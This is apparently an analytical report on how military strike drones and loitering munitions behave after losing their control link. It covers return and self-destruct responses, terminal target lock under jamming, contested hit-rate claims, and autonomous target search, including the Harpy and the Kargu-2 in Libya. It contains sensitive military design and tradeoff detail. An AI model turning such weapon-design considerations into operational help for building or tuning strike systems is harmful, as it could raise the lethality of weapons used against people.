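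A drone that returns successfully can still endanger its crew, because it brings its warhead back with it. If the warhead is armed, a hard landing might set it off. Anyone who follows the drone, perhaps with a reconnaissance drone, may also find the crew. The crew can reduce both risks by choosing a landing point some distance away, but they then have to collect a possibly live weapon from open ground.

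Sometimes the stored home position is wrong. Afman and colleagues found in online discussions among drone owners that the return setting was the most common explanation for drones that flew off. Impatient owners took off before the drone had saved its new home position, so it headed for the previous one, in some cases several states away. Online complaints are poor evidence of how often this happens, but if a military crew moves after launch, its drone might similarly return to a place that is now empty or occupied by other soldiers.

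### When the response fails

A fly-away is a drone that escapes its operator's control and keeps flying. Afman and colleagues cite a Wall Street Journal article about a poll of 774 owners of one popular model. Nearly a third had experienced a fly-away, and 122 of them, or 16 percent of all respondents, never recovered the drone. Each owner may have made hundreds of flights, so the rate per flight was much lower.

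On August 2, 2010, the US Navy lost contact with an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter weighing about 3,000 pounds, some 75 minutes into a test flight in Maryland. According to FlightGlobal, the Navy had programmed the helicopter to return to base if it lost contact, but a software anomaly caused it to veer northwest into restricted airspace near Washington. The operator regained control only after switching to another ground station.

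Reports of the incident disagree on how the helicopter was meant to respond and how long it flew uncontrolled. Defense One's *Drone helicopter violates DC airspace* (2010) says it was meant to land, while Engadget's *MQ-8 Fire Scout UAV resists its human oppressors, joyrides over Washington DC* (2010) says it was meant to circle. The helicopter did not carry out the planned response, whichever it was. Defense One says it flew uncontrolled for more than half an hour, but a Navy spokesman told CBS News that controllers had brought the aircraft back about 20 minutes after losing contact. Engadget notes that the consequences could have been serious if it had been carrying rockets or missiles.

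On January 31, 2017, a US Army RQ-7 Shadow, a fixed-wing reconnaissance drone, took off from Fort Huachuca in Arizona. Ten days later a hiker found it broken in a tree in Colorado, about 600 miles away (Fortune, 2017). *Shadow RQ-7 Drone Goes AWOL* (2017), published by DSIAC, a US Defense Department information center, reports that the drone lost contact almost immediately after launch, when its software should have returned it to the launch site or taken some other preset action. Fortune gives its normal range as 77 miles, which is probably the range of the control link. An aircraft that ignores link loss can keep flying until it runs out of fuel.

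In The Register's *US military drone goes AWOL* (2017), the defense analyst Paul Scharre compares the Shadow with a soldier who gets lost during a navigation exercise. Unlike the drone, the soldier would stop well before reaching Colorado. The article also describes a Shadow that went out of control in 2009 and crashed into a political party's offices in Mosul, Iraq. Nobody was hurt, and the Army called the location a coincidence.

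One of Afman and colleagues' quadcopters was landing with a low battery when it suddenly accelerated upward. The flight controller had recorded throttle commands that the pilot never gave. The drone drifted about 100 yards before its battery ran out and it fell into an empty field. A link-loss response might not have helped, because the software was still receiving what looked like commands.

If every response fails, someone may have to shoot the aircraft down. According to Engadget, the US Air Force had to take down one of its own MQ-9 Reapers, a large armed drone, over Afghanistan in September 2009. None of these accounts lists enemy jamming as the cause, and there are far too few of them to estimate a failure rate. But they show that armed forces cannot count on a programmed response, even on expensive aircraft.

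### Disarming and self-destruction

Disarming returns a warhead to a state in which it should not explode. This protects the crew if the drone comes back, and it makes a landed drone less dangerous to whoever finds it. The easiest case is a warhead that nobody has armed yet. *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue* (Watts and Bode, 2023) reports that the maker of the Switchblade 600, a US loitering munition, requires a person to complete an arming sequence before a strike. If the link fails before that step, the warhead should stay safe.

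An armed warhead can be disarmed only if its fuse can switch back to safe without an operator's command and still has power. A crash can damage the fuse or cut off its power. Nobody on the ground can easily tell whether the warhead has been disarmed, so a bomb-disposal team has to treat the drone as live. Disarming also doesn't stop the enemy from reusing the explosive or studying the radio.

Self-destruction keeps the drone out of enemy hands and limits how far it can fly out of control. It requires a working fuse and an onboard trigger, since the operator's command would have to travel over the failed link. The trigger might be a timer or a boundary the drone must not cross, but a boundary works only if the drone can determine its position. A short timer would destroy drones whose link was about to recover, while a longer one gives the drone time to drift over people or be captured intact.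 If the drone destroys itself with its ordinary warhead and fuse, a faulty fuse prevents both the attack and the self-destruction.

Operators can also trigger a drone's self-destruct mechanism by mistake. The personal blog Christian Fighter Pilot relays a Pentagon test report about a Fire Scout whose operator started its self-destruct mechanism when a headset wire pressed the spacebar. The account is secondhand, and one key press is unlikely to have been enough.

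Afman and colleagues propose a way to end a flight without explosives. In their prototype, small blades cut the spinning propellers shorter, so the drone sinks even at full throttle, but an operator can still steer it if the link works. They designed the cut to be irreversible in flight. The device suits a civilian drone that is out of control. It would bring a strike drone down sooner but leave the warhead and electronics for someone to find.

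### What makers of loitering munitions disclose

Watts and Bode describe 24 loitering munitions, using makers' brochures, government statements, news reports and similar public material available in January 2023. Counting the functions mentioned in their entries gives these totals, some of which overlap:

| Function | Munitions, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Operator can abort the attack | 13 |
| Weapon aborts by itself if the target radar switches off | 2 |
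| Return or recovery | 4 |
| Ditching in a set area | 1 (a variant of the Harpy) |
| Self-destruction | 0 |
| A full link-loss procedure | 0 |

The most common safety function, the operator's ability to abort a strike, stops working when the link is lost. Elbit, the Israeli maker of the SkyStriker, advertises that an operator can abort up to two seconds before impact. That is possible only if commands still reach the weapon at that moment, when it may be very close to a jammer.

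The two weapons that abort by themselves are the Israeli Harpy and the Taiwanese Chien Hsiang, which both home in on radar signals. If the radar goes silent, they break off the attack and resume circling. This works without a control link, but it only responds to the loss of the target and does not protect against attacking the wrong one. Crews can program the Harpy NG, a newer variant, either to ditch in a set area or to attack a secondary target if it does not find its primary one.

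Of the four munitions with a return function, the Israeli Rotem L is closest to a civilian design. Its maker lists an "emergency return home" mode, and according to a trade report, it flies back for a new battery if nobody authorizes an attack. According to Chinese media reports, the CH-901 can return automatically. The Hero-120 can go to a recovery area after an aborted attack. The Orbiter 1K's operator can bring it back if it does not find its target, though this seems to require a working link. None of the four entries lists link loss as a trigger for a return.

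Wahid Nawabi, the head of AeroVironment, proposed dealing with jamming through a weapon that relies less on the control link, rather than one that returns when the link is jammed. He suggested that a future Switchblade 300 could find targets itself and need only a brief signal from the operator to confirm one.

These weapons may have self-destruction or a link-loss procedure despite the zeros in the table. Makers have good reason to keep such details out of brochures, since an enemy could exploit them. Watts and Bode call their entries indicative rather than definite. The catalogue is also more than three years old and may not reflect changes makers have made since.

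### Duds and recovered warheads

A drone that does not explode leaves an explosive charge on the ground, whichever response it followed after losing the link. By Jajcay's figures, nearly one in five of the drones that hit their target failed to explode. Together with the drones that jamming brought down, these may have left explosive charges near the front in as many as 44 of every 100 sorties. The true number is probably lower, because some of the jammed drones would have exploded when they crashed.

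Larger weapons are also found as recognizable wreckage. Watts and Bode cite images that appear to show several Russian KUB loitering munitions in Kyiv in March 2022, a Switchblade 300 in Ukraine's Kharkiv region in May 2022 and an Azerbaijani Orbiter 1K in Nagorno-Karabakh in October 2020. Such images rarely show whether link loss, gunfire or a fault brought the weapon down, or whether its warhead was still live.

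### The responses compared

| Response | What it requires | Main failure under jamming |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the last command | Working flight controls | The drone continues a turn or descent with nobody steering |
| Hover or circle | Position estimate and battery | It stays inside the jammed area until the battery runs low |
| Land | A little battery and a suitable surface | The enemy captures it, or it drifts in the wind without satellite navigation |
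| Climb | Height control and battery | It may gain a clearer path to the jammer as well as to the operator |
| Backtrack | Stored route, position estimate and battery | It cannot follow the route if it loses its position too |
| Return to launch point | Navigation, correct home position and battery for the whole trip | It gets lost without satellite navigation, or leads the enemy to the crew |
| Disarm | A fuse that can return to a safe state, with power | The enemy recovers the drone and explosive, and nobody can be sure the warhead is safe |
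| Self-destruct | A working fuse and an onboard trigger | It destroys a drone whose link would have recovered, or endangers people below |

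## How does a drone strike a target it locked before losing the link?

A drone with terminal guidance can finish its attack after losing the link if the operator marked the target beforehand and the drone's camera keeps a clear enough view of it. Ukraine and Russia both use such drones, and by mid-2026 terminal guidance was common on Ukrainian strike drones. The best-known claim about these drones, that around 80 percent hit their targets, began as a forecast in 2024. The evidence offered for it since then consists of interviews and manufacturers' statements.

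### From the mark to the impact

The pilot first flies the drone by hand until the target is in view. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), a study by Kateryna Bondar of the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a demonstration of the next steps using a module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law. The pilot found a moving truck in a magnified part of the picture and flipped a switch. A red square appeared around the truck, and the software took over flying.

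Two programs then guide the drone. The tracker compares each new video frame with what it has stored about the truck and calculates where the truck is in the picture. The other program steers the drone to bring the truck back toward the center. They repeat this until impact. Tracking and steering use only the camera and a small onboard computer, so the drone needs neither the operator's commands nor satellite navigation for this part of the flight and continues if the link drops.

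After locking a target, the pilot can still intervene while the link lasts. On the VGI-9, which manufacturers described to Bondar as one of the most widely used systems, the pilot can nudge the drone toward a weaker part of the target. The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes a test by NORDA Dynamics, another Ukrainian company, in which the pilot locked onto a moving SUV and lifted his hands from the controller. The drone dived almost to the windshield before he took back control and steered it away, which he could not have done without a link.

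A video that Russian forces reportedly intercepted from a Ukrainian FPV drone shows the sequence in combat. According to Euromaidan Press, a warning of a lost control signal appears several times early in the recording. At 56 seconds, the screen shows that the system is waiting for the pilot to confirm a target. Six seconds later, the drone locks on and the message changes from "Aim" to "Attacking."

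The signal losses in this description come before the lock, so the recording is clearer evidence of a crew using terminal guidance under jamming than of a drone finishing an attack without a link. The pilot still needed working video to find the target and a working command uplink to confirm it, if only for a few seconds. A drone that permanently loses its link before the pilot confirms a target has nothing to steer toward.

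### How far away can the pilot lock?

The pilot has to mark the target before jamming cuts the link, and jamming is strongest near the target. According to Bondar's study, portable Russian jammers cover a radius of roughly 200 to 300 meters around whatever they protect. A drone that can lock only from 200 meters may already be inside that radius when the pilot tries to mark the target.

An unnamed Russian industry source told the state news agency TASS that early versions of a Russian system locked on within 200 meters and newer ones within 1 kilometer. DefenseMirror's *Russia Develops AI Target-Locking Drone Tech Resistant to Electronic Warfare* (2025), which relays the claim, adds that the system, used on Boomerang drones, played a role in the fighting at Chasiv Yar. The source had an interest in promoting the technology and offered no test results, but Ukrainian makers report similar progress.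 NORDA's lock-on range grew from 400 meters to 2,000 meters by summer 2025, according to The New York Times.

A drone flying at 20 meters a second, for example, covers 200 meters in 10 seconds and 2,000 meters in 100 seconds. A longer lock range lets the drone cross a wider jammed area, but the tracker then has to work without a mistake for longer, and the operator may go longer without being able to abort.

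The camera also limits the distance at which a drone can reliably detect a target. Suppose the picture is 640 pixels wide and covers an angle of 90 degrees. At 500 meters, it shows an area 1,000 meters across, so a 7-meter vehicle seen from the side spans only four or five pixels. At 100 meters, the same vehicle spans about 22. A programmer with Ukraine's National Guard, call sign Jack, says in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* that detection quickly becomes unreliable when a target is only a few pixels in size.

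This helps explain why published ranges disagree so much. A Ukrainian drone manufacturer said in May 2025 that FPV cameras could not recognize targets at 500 meters, according to *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Stepanenko, 2025), a report for the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a US research group. Bondar, writing two months earlier, put the average recognition range in combat at 1 kilometer, and up to 2 kilometers in the best conditions. A sharper camera, a narrower lens, or a larger target such as a building could account for the difference. A manufacturer's maximum range probably applies to a target that stands out in good light.

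### Three designs that look alike on video

A drone that keeps flying toward a target after losing its link may be using any of three designs.

| Design | What the software works from | What it suits | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the last course | Direction, speed and height | A large, stationary target straight ahead | The drone flies past a target that moves, or misses because of wind or a small aiming error |
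| Follow a patch of image | The pattern of light and dark the pilot marked | Any object that stands out from its surroundings | The lock slides onto the background |
| Recognize a class of object | Examples from training, such as trucks or tanks | An object that turns, moves or passes through shadow | The lock moves to a similar object |

A drone can hold its last course without a camera. The VGI-9 has a separate "cruise control" mode for this, which the pilot turns on when jamming appears. It keeps the drone's height, speed and direction steady so that the drone can cross the jammed area and the pilot can regain control on the other side. Holding course is a crude way to hit a target. A heading error of one degree makes the drone miss by about 9 meters after flying 500 meters. At 20 meters a second, that flight takes 25 seconds, in which a truck driving at 10 meters a second would travel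 250 meters.

Tracking a patch of the image, often called pixel lock, is much more precise, but the software cannot identify what the patch shows, so only the pilot can tell an enemy vehicle from a friendly one. Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* (2025) compares it to the tracking focus on an ordinary digital camera. During NORDA's test, the pilot turned the drone around, and the cursor briefly indicated that he could lock onto the van he was sitting in.

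Class recognition adds a neural network trained on many labeled pictures. The network can recognize a vehicle passing through shadow or a tree line, where a fixed set of pixels would no longer match. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, founder of The Fourth Law, told the Kyiv Independent that this is among the biggest changes in the company's software.

Some systems combine the last two designs. In the Reuters report *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Hunder, 2025), a Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex says his system tracks the target and also has a "memory bank" trained on motorcycles, cars and other objects. If he places his mark while the drone is still 2 or 3 kilometers from a car, the software adjusts to the car. This helps because a car at that distance is too small to mark precisely. But the software then partly determines what the drone hits. If two cars are close together,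 it could select the one the pilot did not intend.

Outsiders often cannot tell from video which design a drone uses. Early Ukrainian videos of "automated" FPV strikes showed a tank beside a tree line and a parked car. The War Zone's *Automated Terminal Attack Capability Appears To Be Making Its Way Into Ukraine’s FPV Drones* noted that an autopilot holding the drone's last course could have hit either one. A box that follows a vehicle on the screen may only highlight the target for a human who is still steering, as Breaking Defense noted about footage from the Lancet, a Russian loitering munition.

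### Strikes after the link was gone

The New York Times describes one such attack in unusual detail. Russian jammers had stopped two ordinary FPV drones sent against a suspected drone team in warehouses near the village of Borysivka. A Ukrainian crew then sent a Bumblebee, a quadcopter from a venture led by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. The pilot and navigator chose a building, checked it against a digital map and released the drone to attack. The drone lost its connection during the descent but continued and exploded against an outside wall. A second drone filmed the impact.

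This is good evidence that the method can work where a piloted drone had failed. But a building is close to the easiest possible target, because it is large and doesn't move. Nobody could tell whether the explosion had harmed any Russian soldiers.

Mex told Hunder about a harder target, what he said appeared to be a Russian tank 20 kilometers away. "Without the additional guidance, we simply could not hit it," he said. The drone would have locked on from closer than 20 kilometers, since terminal guidance covers only the last part of a flight. This account relies on Mex's memory.

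In a third case, described in *Ukraine’s AI Drones Hunt the Enemy* from CEPA, a Washington policy institute, a drone takes off about 20 kilometers from an enemy vehicle and dives on it with a poor link but a steady lock. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia*, which also features the unit's commander, Heorhii Volkov, describes what may be the same operation, but in its version the crew turned on the AI only after the first drone had hit. Volkov said such systems were most useful once a target was already burning and easy to see.

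Larger drones can lose their link in a dive even without jamming. Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with Ukraine's 413th drone regiment, says the Hornet can lose its Starlink signal during a sharp maneuver or a steep dive, and that target lock then completes the attack, according to the Ukrainian broadcaster 24 Kanal's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026). The operator has already chosen the target before the drone loses the signal.

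Accounts conflict on how Ukraine used AI in its June 2025 attack on Russian airbases. Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI* reported Ukraine's statement that the drones used AI to find and strike aircraft after losing their signal. Lyuba Shipovich, who heads the Ukrainian organization Dignitas, told Euromaidan Press that the AI mainly stabilized the drones and supported their operators, and did not make targeting decisions. Both accounts could be true if operators marked the aircraft before the signal failed, but without knowing whether they did, we can treat the raid only as weak evidence for any particular design.

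Russia was the first to use a lock-on function in combat, on the Lancet in the second half of 2023. It worked badly at first. Stepanenko describes footage from January 2024 in which a Lancet locked onto an armored vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. The following month, the journalist David Hambling suggested in an analysis that Russia had turned the guidance off. A year later he reported that the faults "now seem to have been solved" and that the Lancet used the function in about a third of its attacks, as summarized in Euromaidan Press' *Forbes: Ukrainian AI drones claim 80% hit rate* (2025). Russia has since extended the technology to cheaper and larger drones. In May 2025, developers announced serial production of the Tyuvik, a light attack drone with target homing. According to Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine has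 changed*, a Shahed carrying a camera, an AI module and a radio control system first appeared in combat that June.

### Where the 80 percent figure comes from

In July 2024, Max Makarchuk, the AI lead at Brave1, a Ukrainian government program that supports defense companies, told Reuters that most FPV units were hitting their targets 30 to 50 percent of the time and new pilots as little as 10 percent, while AI-operated drones could reach around 80 percent. The Kyiv Post, which carried the report, presented the last figure as a prediction, as did Reuters that November in The Christian Science Monitor's *Ukraine’s AI drones are now actively deployed in combat*. By October 2025, the US Army War College was presenting it as a result, introducing an article by Kirichenko (2025) with the statement that AI had raised FPV accuracy from 30–50 percent to around 80 percent.

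Bondar's March 2025 study is the most frequently cited source for a similar claim, that autonomous navigation raises the success rate from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. The basis is that several interviewees from Ukrainian military organizations and companies, some of whom sell the systems, agreed the figures were correct. The study doesn't report the number of flights, define success or compare drones with and without autonomous navigation against similar targets.

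Terminal guidance may help an average crew far more than an expert one, because experts succeed more often without it. Bondar says guidance makes a strike three to four times more likely to succeed, which corresponds to a rise from 20 percent to 70 or 80 percent. Starting from 10 percent, the increase would be seven- or eightfold. Bondar also says highly skilled pilots succeed 30 to 50 percent of the time without guidance, so reaching 70 or 80 percent would multiply their success rate by only 1.4 to 2.7.

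The commander of the Typhoon drone unit doubted even that. He told Hambling that his unit's tests were "quite inconclusive" and that a skilled pilot with well-configured equipment could match the developers' 80 percent.

The closest evidence to a field result is Azhnyuk's claim to the Kyiv Independent that his company's products had raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 20 to 80 percent in one brigade. He called the results preliminary, and the article gives neither the number of flights nor the types of target. In the same article, Bondar suspects that marketing drives much of the talk about AI in Ukrainian drones.

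In Jajcay's records from 2024 and 2025, about 53 percent of his team's sorties hit the target, counting hits that failed to explode, and enemy jamming brought down another 31 percent. If terminal guidance had turned every jamming loss into a hit, the total would have been 84 percent. If half of the jammed drones had lost their link before the pilot could lock a target, and guidance had turned only the rest into hits, the total would have been just under 70 percent. By this rough estimate, a team like his could reach 80 percent, but only if pilots nearly always lock in time and the tracker almost never fails.

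Fiber-optic drones are another reason to doubt that the 80 percent figure holds generally. Yas estimates that only about half of them succeed, even without jamming, and radio drones with terminal guidance would have to do considerably better than that. They might against fast targets, where a computer can react sooner than a person, but there is no obvious reason why they would against a dugout in a forest.

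The rate is hard to measure. A drone that finishes its attack without a link sends back no video of the impact, so the crew needs a second drone to see what happened. NORDA's chief operating officer told Reuters in 2024 that strikes could not always be confirmed because of heavy electronic warfare around valuable targets. By then the company had delivered over 10,000 units and could report three tanks "definitely destroyed" and many strikes on logistics targets. Crews may also save guided drones for targets that stand out clearly, which would raise the rate even if the software were no better than a pilot.

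The 2026 sources give better evidence of how widely armies use the technology than of how well it works. Neither the Ukrainian Defense Ministry's description of its guided medium-range drones, reported in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* (2026), nor Zhluktenko's account from August includes a hit rate. A count of all launches, with the point at which each drone lost its link and lock, would be more useful than another estimate.

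### How a lock fails

Smoke, branches or a building can block the camera's view of the target, which engineers call occlusion. A tracker can handle a brief occlusion by assuming that the target keeps moving as before, but this fails if the target stops or turns while hidden. According to Hambling, AI systems struggled to track soldiers in woodland.

Poor contrast is harder to solve because the software cannot separate the target from its surroundings even when the camera has a clear view. The cheap analog cameras on many FPV drones make the problem worse. The Typhoon commander said the target had to be "highly distinguishable from the background," and that such targets were especially difficult to find in summer. He saw more promise in attacks on cars, motorcycles and small groups of infantry on roads.

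A lock can also slide onto the background. As the drone gets closer, the target grows in the picture and shows a different side, so the tracker has to keep updating its stored image. If the marked area includes a little of the ground or a nearby wall, so does the update. After enough updates, the tracker may be following the wall. It can report a strong match throughout, because the wall resembles the latest stored image. This may have happened to the Lancet that hit the debris pile, although footage alone cannot show the cause.

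Trees can confuse recognition software, and it sometimes mistakes puddles with a metallic glint for vehicles, Volkov told Euromaidan Press. His operators double-check automatic locks for this reason, according to CEPA, but they can only do so while they still have video. An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told Euromaidan Press that AI-assisted drones in battlefield tests regularly failed to detect targets that human pilots could see, even though the developers had trained the software on extensive footage of Russian tanks.

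Troops try to cause such errors. Russian units have painted vehicles with zebra-like stripes. According to Stepanenko, Russian forces put tires and different coats of paint on their aircraft after the airbase attack. The Ukrainian Defense Ministry says its software can distinguish real equipment from decoys by shape, surface texture and heat. Neither side has published evidence of how often these measures work.

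Makers and soldiers disagree about how well drones hit moving targets. VGI-9 is supposed to hit vehicles traveling at up to 80 kilometers an hour, and another Ukrainian system, ZIR, at up to 64. But Bohdan, a pilot in Ukraine's 110th Brigade, said in 2025 that the technology his unit tested was "raw" and did not work well against a vehicle on uneven ground. Test conditions may explain some of the difference. In NORDA's test, the drone stayed locked on the SUV for half an hour whatever the driver did, but the test took place in daylight, at low speeds, with no other vehicles or obstacles in the way.

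Even a lock that holds may not be precise enough. Pilots told Bondar to expect a hit within a "reasonable" radius, so the drone will probably hit the tank but not necessarily where its armor is thin. The Russian industry source claims that operators can choose a tank's track or a particular window without leaving the automatic mode, but they would need a working link to do so.

Bad products damaged the technology's reputation early on. The head of the Ukrainian developer Twist Robotics told Euromaidan Press that AI-guided drones were first used on a large scale in March 2024 and that interest had fallen sharply by June. A company had sold military units cheap do-it-yourself kits without training, and the poorly configured systems didn't work. Some of the bad reports from soldiers may therefore describe those kits rather than later systems.

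### When the link and the lock are both gone

If the tracker loses the target after the link has dropped, the drone needs a second fallback. Bondar describes in detail how VGI-9 and The Fourth Law's module normally work but does not say what either does in this case. In principle, there are four possibilities.

The drone can hold its last course. This is simple and may still produce a hit if the drone is close to the target. From farther away, the drone comes down somewhere along its path with a live warhead.

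It can also break off the attack by climbing, returning, landing or disarming. These responses require the same equipment as they do after ordinary link loss, and a cheap FPV drone usually lacks it.

Third, the drone can look for the same target again. The Kyiv Independent describes a test in which a reconnaissance drone photographed a parked car from several angles and passed the pictures to a small attack drone called the D4. Light rain blurred the D4's camera, which sent the drone off course for about 20 minutes. Its operators chose not to touch the controls, and it eventually found the car. The result is impressive, but the car was parked at a training ground and the software had pictures of it.

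If the software can only recognize trucks in general, it is much less certain to find the right one again. A truck driving at 15 meters a second that disappears behind trees for four seconds may reappear 60 meters farther on, or it may have stopped. If another truck is following 50 meters behind, the drone could easily lock onto the wrong one. The software would record that it had found its target again, although no person had selected that vehicle.

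The fourth possibility is that the drone looks for another target. This differs from the third in degree, depending on how long the drone may search, how large an area it may cover and how closely the new object must match the old one. A drone that gives up after two seconds is still carrying out the operator's choice, but one that may accept any military vehicle within several kilometers is choosing targets itself. The same recognition software can support both, so a buyer could not tell them apart by looking at the hardware.

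If the lock shifts to the wrong object, none of these fallbacks trigger, because the software still registers a valid lock. Designers can make the tracker drop the lock when the match weakens, but it will then also abandon some attacks on the correct target when dust or shadow crosses the picture.

### What changed between June 2025 and mid-2026

In June 2025, Stepanenko concluded that neither Russia nor Ukraine had used AI drones at scale. Purchase figures supported this, since the 10,000 AI-enhanced drones Ukraine began buying in 2024 made up about half a percent of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. The manufacturer quoted in her report said that terminal guidance worked normally on fixed-wing drones but only "mediocrely" on the tactical drones used along the front. Both armies had turned to fiber-optic cable instead.

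Use then grew quickly. By the end of 2025, NORDA alone had supplied frontline units with more than 50,000 modules. That is only about 1 percent of Ukraine's FPV production that year, but dozens of other systems were also in service. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) dates large-scale use on FPV drones to 2025 and on fixed-wing medium-range drones to 2026, when they began sustained attacks on Russian supply convoys. In August 2026, Zhluktenko said a significant share of modern Ukrainian drones had target lock. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), flying without a constant live link to a person has become "fairly common in Ukraine."

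These reports mostly update Stepanenko's finding rather than contradict it. Her report distinguished drones that follow a marked target from drones that can select one, and counted only the second kind as fully AI-enabled. The drones that spread over the following year were mainly the kind that follows a marked target. In *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, a Norwegian report from June, Valle (2026) says that people still fly the drones by hand and that neural networks recognize objects and steer the last stretch. Stepanenko later told Euromaidan Press that drones could increasingly pursue a target after an operator had set it, but that automatic decision-making was "still missing."

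Axe goes further and argues that AI guidance has largely solved the jamming problem that disillusioned Jajcay. Ukraine's heavy buying of fiber-optic drones in early 2026 suggests that it hasn't, since those purchases would make little sense if a $50 to $150 module had made jamming harmless. The medium-range drones are also an easier case for AI guidance because they often attack trucks on open roads, and with the Hornet's satellite link, terminal guidance may have to cover only the final dive. ISW's George Barros was more cautious in Forbes' *Ukrainian AI Drones Are Tearing Into Russian Logistics*, crediting Ukraine with a "marginal upper hand" in drone technology.

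## What if the drone goes on searching for a target by itself?

A drone that loses its link can keep flying and look for a target that no person has selected. People have to decide before launch where it may search, what it may attack and when it must give up, because nobody can correct it after the link is lost. Some weapons have long been able to search for radars on their own, and Russia and Ukraine are now testing drones that search with a camera. In July 2026, a Russian drone that Ukrainian investigators say chose its own target killed three people in Zaporizhzhia. That drone apparently had no control link, and there is still no well-documented case of a drone that lost a working link and then picked a target itself.

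### What people have to decide before launch

The search area limits which objects the drone can come across, provided the drone knows its own position. If jamming blocks satellite navigation and the drone's position estimate is off by 500 meters, the area it searches shifts by the same distance. Near a town, that could include streets the planners meant to exclude.

The target classes are the kinds of object the drone may attack, such as tanks or rocket launchers. Software trained on pictures of these classes will also identify other objects as targets if they look similar enough.

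A time limit matters because the planners' information goes out of date and a longer search covers more ground. A drone that flies at 60 kilometers an hour and can recognize vehicles in a strip 300 meters wide covers 6 square kilometers in 20 minutes and 18 in an hour.

Designers also have to set the minimum confidence score that the recognition software must give a possible match before the drone attacks. Suppose that, at a given setting, the software wrongly accepts one in 500 harmless vehicles. If the area contains no real target, a drone that passes 50 vehicles has about a 10 percent chance of attacking one of them, and a drone that passes 300 has about a 45 percent chance. A stricter setting reduces these errors but makes the drone miss more real targets.

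How often the software is right also depends on how common real targets are. Suppose it accepts as targets 90 percent of military trucks and 2 percent of civilian ones, on a road with 50 civilian trucks for every military one. More than half of the trucks it accepts will be civilian. These figures are illustrative, but the same problem affects any search for something rare.

Someone also has to decide what the drone does if it finds no target. It can return, land, ditch or destroy itself, with the same requirements and drawbacks as after ordinary link loss. Designers may be tempted to let a one-way drone accept weaker matches as its battery runs down, which would waste fewer drones but hit the wrong object more often.

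### Searching as a fallback, or from launch

If searching is only a fallback, an operator supervises the flight until the link fails, and the software starts searching for a target when the timeout expires. Too short a timeout does more harm here than on a drone that hovers or turns back, because losing the signal for a few seconds could start an unsupervised search. Designers also have to decide whether the operator regains control if the signal returns.

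A drone built without a control link has no link-loss response. Jamming the control frequencies does nothing to it, and nobody can abort its attack after launch.

The Molfar Intelligence Institute's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026), a Ukrainian study of Russian long-range weapons, explains that an army without satellite internet or relays might want such a drone to hit moving targets far behind the front. The drone can search a set area for them. Without it, the army can attack only places that far away whose coordinates it already knows.

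Molfar also argues that existing hardware and software allow drones to find and attack targets without an operator. It adds that even if the software is wrong 25 percent of the time, the number of drones makes up for the errors. This is true for an attacker who counts only the targets destroyed. But if the errors include attacks on the wrong objects, those attacks increase in proportion to the number of drones sent.

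### The Harpy

According to Bode and Watts in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, the Israeli Harpy, which homes in on radar signals and needs no human input after launch, is one of the earliest loitering munitions. It starts searching for a target at launch rather than after losing the control link.

The Harpy looks for radar signals, which is easier than recognizing a truck in a camera image because a working radar transmits a strong signal with a recognizable pattern. Air-defense radars are military equipment, so a weapon that identifies one correctly has usually found a military target. But airports and ships use radar too, and the weapon cannot tell from a signal who is standing next to the antenna.

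### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2 is a small rotary-wing loitering munition made by the Turkish state-owned company STM. It became famous because of two paragraphs in a 548-page report published in 2021 by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya, which monitors the arms embargo on the country. The panel wrote that in 2020, as Turkish-backed forces of the Government of National Accord drove back those of the commander Khalifa Haftar, drones and loitering munitions "hunted down and remotely engaged" supply convoys and retreating troops.

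The panel classed the Kargu-2 as a lethal autonomous weapons system and wrote that such weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with their operator. It called this "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability."

The report does not explicitly say that the weapon killed anyone, as an NPR story carried by WRVO (2021) pointed out. It also does not establish whether the Kargu-2 was in autonomous or manual mode, according to bne IntelliNews' *Turkey ‘possibly behind world’s first battlefield killing by autonomous combat drone’*. Some commentators still took the incident as possibly the first killing by an autonomous drone.

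The panel's wording supports both cautions. It attributed the attacks on convoys to remotely piloted drones "or" autonomous weapons and other loitering munitions, without saying which of them hit what. Its sentence about connectivity describes the weapons' programming rather than any particular strike, and cites no source. The annex on the Kargu-2 is an infographic. The phrase "significant casualties" shortly afterward refers to Haftar's Pantsir air-defense systems. News reports often date the episode to March 2020, when the offensive began, but the panel gave no date for a Kargu-2 attack and listed the weapon's transfer to Libya as identified on May 27.

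The French military site Theatrum Belli adds that the panel worked mostly from a distance, because of the fighting and the pandemic, and relied largely on testimony and social media. It argues that without equipment to intercept the drones' radio signals, the panel could hardly have known the drones were flying autonomously.

STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, denied that the drone attacks by itself and said that an operator has to press a button, according to EurAsian Times. He had an interest in saying so, and the company had previously advertised autonomous attack capabilities. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn, quoted in George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren’t science fiction* (2021), said that the weapon was capable of attacking people autonomously, but that "we don't know" whether anyone had used it that way.

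The panel's list of arms supplied to the same side also includes a Harpy, identified in April 2020. The Harpy is a clearer example of a weapon that searches for targets by itself, though the list does not record what it attacked.

### Russia's V2U and the Molniya without an antenna

The V2U, a Russian attack drone with a wingspan of about 1.2 meters, appeared at the front in spring 2025. Analysts have examined crashed V2Us. According to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s new V2U AI drone hunts Ukraine’s best weapons*, the drone can navigate by terrain matching, and it searches for tanks, artillery, air-defense systems and other vehicles that match images loaded before launch.

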